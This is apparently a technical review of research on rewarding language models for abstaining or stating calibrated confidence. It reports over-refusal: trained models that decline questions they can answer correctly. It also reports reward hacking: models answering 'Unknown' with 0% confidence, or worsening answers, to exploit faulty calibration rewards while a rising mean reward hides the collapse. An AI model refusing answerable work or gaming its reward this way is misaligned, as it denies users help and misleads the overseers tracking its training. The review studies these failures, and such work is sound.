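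These results are compatible. Damani and colleagues show that the best behaviour is the right one when a = 1, and Che and colleagues show that the training signal towards it may be weak on the hardest questions. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward at a = 1, compared with 0.11 at a = 2. How often this matters is less clear. If a model never answers a question correctly in training, a larger weight on correctness won't help, because there is no success to reward. The extra weight should help most on questions that the model occasionally gets right while reporting very low confidence.

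*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) describes the same weakness differently. With a = 1, the lowest reward for a right answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one. The paper proposes a reward that gives a right answer at least 1, even at 0% confidence, and a wrong answer at most 0. Setting a to 2 produces the same limits.

The extra weight is equivalent to asking more questions at a threshold of 0, where the payoff is y. Using a = 2 is the same as asking a third of all questions at that threshold and drawing t evenly from 0 to 1 for the rest. This partly trains the model for an ordinary accuracy test, which rewards improving answers that a cautious system would withhold.

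The theory sets no upper limit on the weight a, because the best report is p whatever the value of a. In practice, a very large weight would probably make confidence harder to train, because differences in reward due to correctness would be much larger than those due to the stated probability.

The logarithmic score is harder to repair. Damani and colleagues show that a proper rule can work with a correctness reward if there is a limit to how much the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same stated confidence, c. The weight on correctness must be large enough to cover that difference. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score it has no limit, because the penalty for a right answer grows without bound as the stated confidence approaches 0. With a weight of 1, a model that reports its confidence honestly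 gains by slightly worsening any answer with less than about a 27% chance of being right. A weight of 2 lowers that figure to 12%, and no finite weight brings it to 0. Wu and colleagues use a logarithmic reward that leaves out thresholds very close to 0 and 1. This bounds the scores, and because the reward is still an average over thresholds, it doesn't give models a reason to make their answers worse.

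### The limits of calibration as a target

An honest report can only reflect information available to the model about its answers. If nothing in its processing distinguishes the two groups of questions in the worked example, its best report under any strictly proper scoring rule is 55% for every question. That report is calibrated but doesn't help in choosing which answers to withhold.

The Brier score does at least distinguish the two models. Reporting 55% throughout gives an average squared error of 0.2475, while reporting 90% and 20% gives 0.125. Training on the Brier score therefore rewards a model for separating the two groups, if it can learn to. Training on calibration error does not, because both models have a calibration error of 0.

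Real confidence scores can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Damani and colleagues compared several ways of assigning confidence to the same answers, 63% of which were right. One was a linear classifier trained on the model's activations, and another was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

| Confidence score | Calibration error | AUROC | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
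| Classifier on activations | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The classifier is better calibrated than the token probabilities, but it ranks right answers above wrong ones barely better than chance. Reporting 63% for every answer would have given an average squared error of 0.23, slightly lower than the classifier's. The token probabilities are far too high, but their ranking is a much better guide to which answers to withhold. A developer with some graded answers could rescale the probabilities without changing that ranking. Because the classifier also has the lower squared error here, a developer should compare the two methods after rescaling, or at the thresholds that matter in use.

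Results for Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions from the benchmark review, include each model's calibration error as well as its accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues looked at them in mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70%, which the test's creators suggested might indicate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. They would often prefer a system to withhold such answers, since some users ignore low-confidence warnings. A program that compared c with t would withhold all of them and score 0 at every penalty, the same as a program that never answers.

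## What happens when "I don't know" is rewarded directly?

A three-way reward turns the penalised score into a training signal by assigning separate values to a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Since 2025, several groups have trained open language models with such rewards. Most of the models gave fewer wrong answers afterwards, although the runs by Terven and colleagues were inconclusive. A few models learned to abstain on every question, including some they could have answered reliably.

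Some groups give 0 for an abstention and vary the error penalty L. Others give 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and vary the reward for abstaining. In the second scheme, the threshold t is (1 + abstention reward)/2, so abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

### Fewer wrong answers to factual questions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets t at 0.5. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. In one setting the model received up to 50 web pages that might contain the answer, and in the other it relied on memory alone.

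The training used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares a group of responses to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, called the baseline, from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

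This procedure in effect uses the answers in each group to estimate whether the question is worth answering. With a penalty of 1, abstentions become more likely if the group has more wrong answers than right ones, and less likely if the reverse is true.

Wei and colleagues compared the three-way reward with a two-way reward that gave −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of CRAG questions each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer.

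| Model and setting | Before training | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with web pages | 49 / 44 / 8 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 57 / 19 / 24 |
| Llama, from memory | 40 / 45 / 15 | 43 / 57 / 0 | 39 / 16 / 45 |
| Qwen, with web pages | 49 / 38 / 13 | 54 / 45 / 1 | 50 / 17 / 32 |
| Qwen, from memory | 31 / 48 / 21 | 35 / 65 / 0 | 25 / 9 / 66 |

The two-way reward produced the most right answers in every row and almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it raised the score by 22 to 34 points per 100 questions compared with the untrained model. Llama even gave more right answers than it did before training when it had web pages to read. Qwen, working from memory, gave about 6 fewer right answers and 39 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

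The abstentions were not random. On a subset of difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, the Llama model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the rest. The version trained with the two-way reward was wrong on nearly the whole subset.

The results were weaker on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several linked facts. Training cut the share of questions that Llama with retrieved documents got wrong from 73% to 15.9%, but it got 15.0% right, so it would have scored slightly higher by abstaining on everything. Both models scored below 0, with and without documents.

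Gains were smaller for stronger models. On CRAG with web pages, training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 32 points and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 8.5.

Wei and colleagues also tried other abstention rewards and concluded that 0 works best. They based this on a score with a penalty of 1, which is the penalty that an abstention reward of 0 implies. Rescoring their results with a penalty of 3 changes the order:

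| Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Right / wrong / abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 58 / 27 / 15 | 31 | −23 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 57 / 19 / 24 | 37 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 51 / 16 / 34 | 35 | 3 |

The model trained for a threshold of 0.75 does best at that threshold, but only narrowly beats abstaining on every question. A developer should therefore choose the abstention reward to match the penalty that will apply when the model is used.

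A more elaborate reward lowered the score from 37 to 33. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question in advance, labelled the question unknown if none was right, and gave a full point for abstaining on unknown questions. They suspect that the labels went out of date as the model's knowledge changed during training. In 2026, Gao and colleagues' KARL made the reward depend on an estimate of what the model knows, and Pan and colleagues' TIAR changed how much weight training gives to the advantages of abstentions.

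### A separate model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call their version of the three-way reward Reinforced Hesitation. They first tested 11 leading models without training them, stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. Even when the penalty was as high as 100 points, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles about five to seven people, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies. About two-thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest were hard. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, with L fixed for each training run at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20.

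With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. Mohamadi and colleagues report that this cut wrong answers to below 2%. (They also report that 95% of the answers it gave on held-out puzzles were right, which implies an error rate nearer 4%.)

In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The table gives results per 100 problems, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

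| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 11 | about 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88 | 6 | 6 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63 | 3 | 34 | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed about five wrong answers and one right answer. A penalty of 10 removed another three or four wrong answers but also 25 right ones, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. Each of these models did best at the penalty it was trained for, but across all five penalties in the experiment, the model trained for a given penalty came first in only three.

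A developer would prefer one model that adjusts to whatever penalty is stated in the question, as an open rubric requires. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one by picking a random penalty for each problem and putting it in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between penalties of 0 and 10, while the separately trained models differed by 34 points. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better than the adjustable one. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalties acted partly as noise in the reward during training.

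The puzzle experiment also shows that a trained model may abstain too often. On its first attempt, the model trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of the puzzles and abstained on 19.5%. When the researchers asked again after each abstention, up to 64 attempts in all, it solved 92.5% and abstained on only 0.5%. Abstentions fell by 19 points and right answers rose by 15, so the model was right on about 79% of the puzzles it first declined and later answered, although its threshold for answering was only 50%. The extra attempts take more computation, so a single response might not have done as well, but the model could clearly solve many of these puzzles.

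The runs with the two largest penalties were less stable. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to about 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually abstained on every puzzle.

This last model, trained with a penalty of 20, did worse under its own scoring rule than the model trained with a penalty of 10, although Mohamadi and colleagues present it as the cautious end of a range. When they rescored the model trained at 10 with a penalty of 20, it earned 56 points per 100 puzzles, while the model trained at 20 could score only 0. The same small model could therefore tell many of the safe puzzles apart from the rest, but training at the higher penalty did not elicit this ability.

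### Too many abstentions, or none

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) observed a similar failure at much lower thresholds. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

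| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite's abstention rate went from 7% to 78% and then 100% over a fairly small range of rewards. Qwen's changed more gradually. With an abstention reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27% to 10%, but its right answers fell from 65% to 48%. That reward implies a penalty of about 1.9 for each wrong answer, and at that penalty Qwen's score rose from 15 to 29. With an abstention reward of 0, which implies a penalty of 1, its score fell from 38 to 29, even though training rewarded that score. The test set had only about 100 questions, though, so this 9-point drop could be chance.

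On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of the problems before training, which was too rare for training to reinforce. With an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained after training, although its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

Jha and colleagues therefore added a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model imitated example answers, 30% of which they had replaced at random with "I don't know". With an abstention reward of −0.5, the final model was right on 35% of the problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. Its error rate was half that of the original model. But if a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero, it scores 9 points per 100 problems, compared with 32 for the model that never abstained.

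They also tried replacing only the answers Granite had got wrong, which taught it to abstain on about 60% of questions before reinforcement learning began. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of 0, the model abstained on 96% of the mathematics problems and got 2% right.

### How a model can drift into refusing everything

During reinforcement learning, developers usually keep a model from drifting too far with a KL anchor, a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities depart from those of the starting model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Training maximises the mean reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the anchor's strength. Wei and colleagues used a β of 0.001.

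Che and colleagues proved that this anchor offers almost no protection against a slide into refusing everything. In their basic model, the system first decides whether to answer. Let q be the probability that it answers, and let v be the internal score that determines q:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

Training changes v. Let m = p − (1 − p)L be the expected score for answering, and let v₀ be the starting value of v. The two forces on v are then:

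push from the reward = q(1 − q) × m

pull from the anchor = −q(1 − q) × β(v − v₀)

Both contain the factor q(1 − q), which measures how much a small change in v alters q. When the model hardly ever answers, q is close to 0 and so is this factor. The reward then has little effect on the model, and the anchor does little to pull it back.

The worked example shows how large the two forces are. With a penalty of 3, an answer in that example scores −0.8 points on average. For simplicity, suppose that the model answers every question with the same probability q, starting at 0.9, and that β is 0.001.

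| Probability of answering, q | q(1 − q) | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.072 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.20 | +0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.072 | +0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | −0.0079 | +0.00007 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0008 | +0.00001 |

The push is towards refusal all the way down, and the pull is never more than about 1% of it.

The anchor's penalty for total refusal is also limited. The divergence at q = 0 is ln(1/(1 − q₀)), where q₀ is the starting probability of answering. For a q₀ of 0.9, this is 2.3. Refusing everything raises the mean reward from −0.72 to 0, so β would have to exceed 0.72/2.3, or about 0.31, for the anchor to cancel the gain. Che and colleagues give typical values of β as 0.001 to 0.05. Computed in the other direction, from the starting model to the trained one, the divergence grows without limit as q approaches 0. This would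 keep the model answering at least occasionally, but developers don't normally use this version.

The training curve can hide the problem. In this example the mean reward is −0.8q, so it rises towards 0 as the model stops answering. The rise slows because, once q is small, it falls at a rate proportional to q². Doubling the training time then roughly halves q, and with it the gap between the mean reward and 0. A developer who looked only at the reward would see steady improvement that levels off near 0, although the best policy in the worked example earns 0.3 per question.

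### Three conditions for collapse

In the class of models that Che and colleagues analysed, the collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average. This is the case when the average p over the training questions is below t.
- The questions share a bounded readout, meaning that the model decides whether to answer them all from the same internal signal, and that this signal has a fixed range, such as 0 to 1.
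- Abstention is a discrete action that the model can take during training.

If the first condition fails, the average push is towards answering, so the model has no reason to start refusing everything.

The second condition explains why refusal spreads to questions that the model can answer. If each question had its own v, training would move v towards v₀ + m/β. In the worked example, v would rise by 0.6/0.001 = 600 for questions in the first group and fall by 2.2/0.001 = 2,200 for those in the second. The model would answer all of the first group and none of the second, as Chow's rule requires. But a language model uses the same weights for every question, so training that makes it less likely to answer the second group also makes it less likely to answer the first.

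The model can in principle recover by giving more weight to the signal that separates the groups. The signal has a fixed range, so only a larger weight can move the groups further apart, but the weight grows very slowly once the model has almost stopped answering. Recovery time rises exponentially with the weight required, so Che and colleagues describe the collapse as a very long plateau rather than a permanent state.

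Removing the third condition is the basis of their remedy, which is to train stated confidence and apply the threshold only in use.

Che and colleagues simulated the process with the same mix of questions as in the worked example and a penalty of 4.5, which makes t about 0.82. In the most favourable version, the model had a strong internal signal of which kind of question it faced, and the best policy was to answer 47% of the questions for an average score of 0.2. After 10,000 units of training time, the simulated model answered no questions. With a penalty of 1, t is 0.5 and the average p of 0.55 exceeds it, so the first condition fails. In that case, the simulated model did as well as the best policy.

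### How normalisation can erase the penalty

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cause a separate problem. Consider a group of eight responses, with one wrong answer and seven abstentions. The rewards are −L and seven zeros. Then:

mean reward = −L/8

standard deviation = L√7/8

advantage of the wrong answer = (−L + L/8) / (L√7/8) = −√7, or about −2.65

L cancels out, so the wrong answer has the same advantage whether the penalty is 1 or 100. If the single answer is right, its advantage is +√7. When answers are this rare, right and wrong answers have equal and opposite effects on training, as if the penalty were 1. Training therefore makes answering more likely whenever p is above 0.5, whatever threshold the developer intended.

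Suppose the penalty is 9, so t is 0.9, and the model has a 60% chance of being right. An answer scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average, so the model should abstain. But the average advantage of a lone answer is 0.6√7 − 0.4√7, or about +0.53, so training encourages the model to answer.

The effect appears when the chance of answering is well below one divided by the group size. At higher answer rates, the penalty still determines whether training favours answering. For a question with a p between 0.5 and t, training can therefore push the answer rate down when answers are common and up when they are rare, until it settles at an intermediate level that depends on the group size. Doubling the number of responses per question would change how often the model answered such questions, even if the penalty stayed the same.

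If all eight responses are abstentions, every reward is 0 and the group provides no training signal. When the model answers with a probability of 0.001, this happens in 99.2% of groups. Some training methods discard such groups and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the expected effect of the reward per sampled response, because finding a usable group requires generating many more responses.

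They checked these predictions on data from a real model, keeping the model fixed and training only a decision rule with four parameters. When answers were rare, training changed the rule in the same way whether the penalty was 1, 4 or 9.

### Tests on complete language models

Che and colleagues then trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, with a penalty of 4.5. They built the training set to meet the first condition. On 80% of the questions the model had roughly a 15% to 35% chance of being right, and on the other 20% it had a chance of at least 90%. The model's first token had to be either a symbol for answering or one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering from the model's output instead of estimating it from samples.

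They tracked 500 questions of the easier kind that were not in the training set. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000.

When the researchers forced the model to answer the same questions, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training, so it could still answer them correctly. An answer with a 95% chance of being right earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.725 points on average, so the model was refusing questions on which it could have scored well.

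To test whether the harder questions caused the collapse, each of three runs was paired with a control that used the same data and random numbers but ignored the rewards on the harder questions. In all three controls, the median probability of answering the easier questions stayed at 1.000 at every check, so learning to refuse the harder questions had led the model to refuse the easier ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient was 0 in the collapsed models and the anchor's gradient was almost 0. In the control, the size of the reward gradient was 108.

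These runs compared each response with the average of the others for the same question and did not divide by the standard deviation, so the erased penalty cannot have caused the collapse.

Che and colleagues ran the larger Qwen2.5-7B only once. It was already cautious, and when offered the chance to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it could get right. It also collapsed within ten steps, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median recovered to 1.0 between roughly steps 6,300 and 7,900, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many of the easier questions. A late recovery fits the theory, but one run can't show how the length of the plateau depends on model size.

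### Why other models did not collapse

Che and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and the successes of TruthRL and TIAR. Both methods already use a penalty of 1, so nothing changes if normalisation replaces the penalty with 1. Che and colleagues also suggest that the training data may not have met the first condition, particularly where the model had web pages to help it. Where the condition did hold, they say, a rising mean reward might be a sign of the plateau rather than evidence against it.

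The last point doesn't apply to TruthRL's main results, because Wei and colleagues report correct answers and abstentions as well as scores. Their model answers 57% of questions correctly, so it has not collapsed into always abstaining.

The other two explanations can be compared with the published runs. The third column of the table below gives the accuracy of a similar model that answered all or nearly all questions, which roughly indicates the average p. The first condition holds where this accuracy is below the threshold.

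| Study and task | Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Threshold | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, medicine | Granite-3.3-2B | 47% | 38% | 7% |
| Jha and colleagues, medicine | Granite-3.3-2B | 47% | 50% | 78% |
| Jha and colleagues, medicine | Granite-3.3-2B | 47% | 65% | 100% |
| Jha and colleagues, medicine | Qwen-3-4B | 68% | 65% | 41% |
| Wei and colleagues, with web pages | Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 50% | 24% |
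| Wei and colleagues, from memory | Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 50% | 66% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, MATH | Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 91% | 34% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B | 84% | 91% | about 33% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B | 84% | 95% | 100% |

Total refusal occurred only where the threshold was above the model's accuracy, as the theory predicts. This is weaker support than it looks, because a well-trained model should also abstain more when the threshold is high. Three other models had thresholds above their accuracy and still answered a third or more of the questions. The first condition therefore seems necessary for a collapse but not sufficient, as the theory also implies. Qwen2.5-7B had only 35% accuracy from memory, so the suggestion that TruthRL's data did not meet the condition is probably wrong for that model.

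Even with a low penalty for wrong answers, a model can learn to abstain on nearly every question. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues kept the penalty at 1 but replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a simple rule-based program. The final model gave no right answers, was wrong on 3.6% of the questions and abstained on the rest. The program probably marked many right answers as wrong because of their wording. This could push the average reward for answering below 0, though Wei and colleagues did not test that explanation.

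In their experiments with complete models, Che and colleagues tested only two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, on questions with short answers, and they designed the training mixture to cause a collapse. Their proof for complete sequences of text assumes that separate parameters control answers and refusals, whereas an ordinary language model uses the same ones for both. The 1.5B and 7B runs suggest that the result extends to ordinary models, but those models had to choose between answering and refusing with their first token. Che and colleagues did not test models that reason before deciding whether to refuse, as a chatbot can. The models in the puzzle experiment did reason first, and the one with a penalty of 20 still ended up refusing everything, but nobody has measured whether its reward gradient and anchor faded in the same way.

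A developer who uses a three-way reward can at least watch for a collapse by tracking coverage on questions that the model is known to answer correctly. In the 1.5B runs, this would have revealed the failure within ten steps. Mean reward alone is a poor guide because it rises during a collapse.

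## Does it work better to train stated confidence?

During training, a model can answer every question and state a confidence c, and the two are scored together. Because refusing isn't an option, the model can't learn to refuse everything. A program applies the threshold t only when people use the model.

In the worked example, a model trained this way should report 90% on 50 questions and 20% on the other 50. With a penalty of 3 for errors, the program would show only the 50 answers with 90% confidence, and with no penalty it would show all 100. The developer could change the penalty without retraining the model.

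### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call their version of this approach reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Each response has four labelled parts in a fixed order: the model's reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the longer of their two prompts, they ask the model for specific doubts and tell it not to use the analysis to correct its answer.

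The reward is ay − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The correctness weight a is set to 1, which is the smallest value for which Damani and colleagues' proof holds and the boundary case that Che and colleagues warn about. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer scores only −0.01. A separate reward for keeping to the format has the same weight as the confidence score.

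Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, with GRPO, but did not divide by the standard deviation or use a KL anchor. One run used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, in which the model must combine facts from two passages hidden among irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the necessary passages for two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Another run used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

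The table shows the results of the HotpotQA run. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the payoff per 100 questions, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This average is half the difference between accuracy and mean squared error. Abstaining on every question would score 0.

| Test | Training | Right answers | AUROC | Calibration error | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
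| HotpotQA | None | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | −7 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 13 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 21 |
| Six other question sets | None | 53% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 6 |
| Six other question sets | Correctness only | 54% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 4 |
| Six other question sets | RLCR | 56% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 18 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lost about one right answer in 100. Most of the gain in payoff there came from a general reduction in confidence. Assigning 62% confidence to all of the RLCR model's answers would have given a payoff of about 19, only slightly less than the model achieved with its own reports. The model also learned to rank its answers by how likely they were to be right, though not very well (its AUROC was 0.69).

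The mathematics run gave a similar result. Accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for training on correctness alone, and calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. On five other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.25 instead of 0.49.

### A threshold that the user sets

Wu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) started from a setting where the user chooses a threshold and the system should answer when the model's confidence reaches it. Their main reward has the same formula as RLCR's. Another version gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, for users who want either a best guess or near certainty.

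Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 competition problems with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that also trains a second network, the critic, to predict a response's reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's prediction estimates p, so they also tested it as a confidence score that the model doesn't have to write.

The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The last column is calculated for a program that withholds answers with less than 50% confidence and loses 1 point for each wrong answer it shows.

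| Model | Right if it answers everything | AUROC | Calibration error | Score, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.72 | 0.63 | −37 |
| Trained on correctness only | 36% | 0.79 | 0.56 | −25 |
| Trained on stated confidence | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 18 |
| Critic's prediction | 39% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 40 |

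Training on stated confidence raised the small model's score by 43 points compared with training on correctness alone, without reducing its accuracy. The model also scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered more questions correctly but stated high confidence in nearly all its answers. The two commercial models date from 2025 and had no special training for this test, only a prompt asking for their confidence.

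Wu and colleagues emphasise a measure on which the small trained model scores 0.80 and GPT-5 scores 0.21. It measures how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when a model withholds answers below a confidence threshold, averaged over all thresholds and expressed as a logarithm. If the thresholds are evenly spread, this equals the logarithm of the model's average confidence when right divided by its average confidence when wrong. The trained model was 2.2 times as confident when right as when wrong, and GPT-5 only 1.2 times. But the measure leaves out how often each model is right to begin with. Averaged over the thresholds, GPT-5 would still give about 2.6 right answers for every wrong one, compared with about 1.5 for the trained model.

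### Flagging individual claims

A long answer may contain one doubtful step among many sound ones, so Wu and colleagues also trained the model to divide its final solution into claims, each with a confidence and a short explanation of any doubt. The system highlights claims whose confidence is below the user's threshold instead of deleting them, because a mathematical argument with a missing step may no longer make sense.

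Only the final answer had a known grade, so training could score the claim confidences only after they were combined into one number. One method multiplies them. If a solution has ten claims and the model gives each 80%, the product is 11%. Because errors often occur together, 11% may be reasonable for the whole solution even though 80% is too high for most of the claims. The other method takes the lowest confidence in the solution. To report 11% overall, the model has to give 11% to at least one claim, preferably the weakest.

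GPT-5 judged whether claims on BeyondAIME were correct. The AUROC for claims rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the minimum. The practical gain was modest. With the minimum, the model made 7 more correct claims than incorrect ones per 100. Counting only claims left unflagged at a 50% threshold raised the margin to 15. The results are still encouraging because the model learned to locate some of its errors without claim-level labels in training.

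### Which rewards can a model exploit?

RLCR's correctness weight might be too low for the hardest questions, where a model can gain little by improving its answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tests this by reporting accuracy separately for easy and hard questions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with accuracy on easy questions first in each cell and accuracy on hard questions second. The passages test is HotpotQA with some passages removed.

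| Reward | Passages | BigMath | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% / 21% | 95% / 32% | 53% / 42% |
| Brier, a = 0.5 | 53% / 10% | 95% / 32% | 0% / 0% |
| Brier, a = 1 (as in RLCR) | 63% / 20% | 95% / 31% | 51% / 40% |
| Logarithmic, a = 1 | 20% / 2% | 94% / 27% | 0% / 0% |
| Logarithmic, a = 5.3 | 63% / 21% | 95% / 31% | 53% / 43% |
| Average of unscaled penalties | 61% / 19% | 95% / 32% | 33% / 29% |

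The Brier reward with a = 1 lost only 1 or 2 points on the hard questions, too little to show that the weak incentive does harm in practice. Halving the weight to a = 0.5 meant the model could earn more reward by giving up on any question it had less than a 50% chance of getting right. On the passages test, accuracy then fell by about half on hard questions and by a sixth on easy ones, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath, the model stopped giving right answers altogether. On BigMath, the same reward did almost no damage, so models don't always exploit a bad incentive.

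Models trained with one of the faulty rewards sometimes exploited it by abstaining: they answered "Unknown", which the grader marked as wrong, and reported 0% confidence. Abstention stayed rare with the logarithmic score and a weight of 5.3. A developer who trains stated confidence should therefore check that the model still attempts to answer, since a model that has stopped doing so can still get a good calibration score.

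The last row of the table shows the reward obtained by averaging the original error penalties without rescaling them. It punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence, and it shifted models toward underconfidence. A model can't gain under this reward by making its answers worse, but training with it still lowered performance on easy DeepMath problems by 20 points, so a theoretically sound reward can still give poor results in training.

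The other tests used Qwen3-4B on DeepMath and the passages, and Gemma 4 E2B on the passages only. Rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily generally produced less confident models, as intended. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses did not follow the required format.

### The same questions that caused collapse

Che and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with a three-way reward. They trained stated confidence on the same mixture of trivia questions on which Qwen2.5-1.5B had learned to refuse everything within ten steps. This time the model had to answer every question, the correctness weight was 2, and the system applied the threshold of about 0.82 only afterwards.

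| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, start | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, end (three runs) | 0.78 to 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, end (one run) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

Training stated confidence raised coverage where the three-way reward had driven it almost to 0. In the simulation where the three-way reward had also ended in total refusal, trained confidence earned 0.194 out of a possible 0.199 points per question.

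However, Che and colleagues measured the models' confidence with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations after it processes the question, instead of having the models write it down. Their experiment doesn't show that confidence stated in words would train as well. RLCR and the experiments by Wu and colleagues did train written confidence, but not on a mixture chosen to make direct abstention fail.

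The probe also worked poorly in the smaller model. At first, it let through only 47% of answers to questions that the model could get right more than 90% of the time. The improvement in its Brier score doesn't prove that it learned to rank answers, either. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same questions, reporting 69% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the trained probe's 0.22. For the 7B model, reporting 94% every time would have given 0.06, close to the probe's 0.05. The results are good evidence that training confidence can avoid a collapse, but weaker evidence that it teaches a model which answers to withhold.

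### Can a model learn to follow a stated threshold?

Wu and colleagues turned to stated confidence after a more direct method failed. They had put a random threshold and the matching penalty in each training question and let the model decide whether to answer. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model abstained too often even when the threshold was 0. They attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once. Mohamadi and colleagues' model with random penalties had a similar problem.

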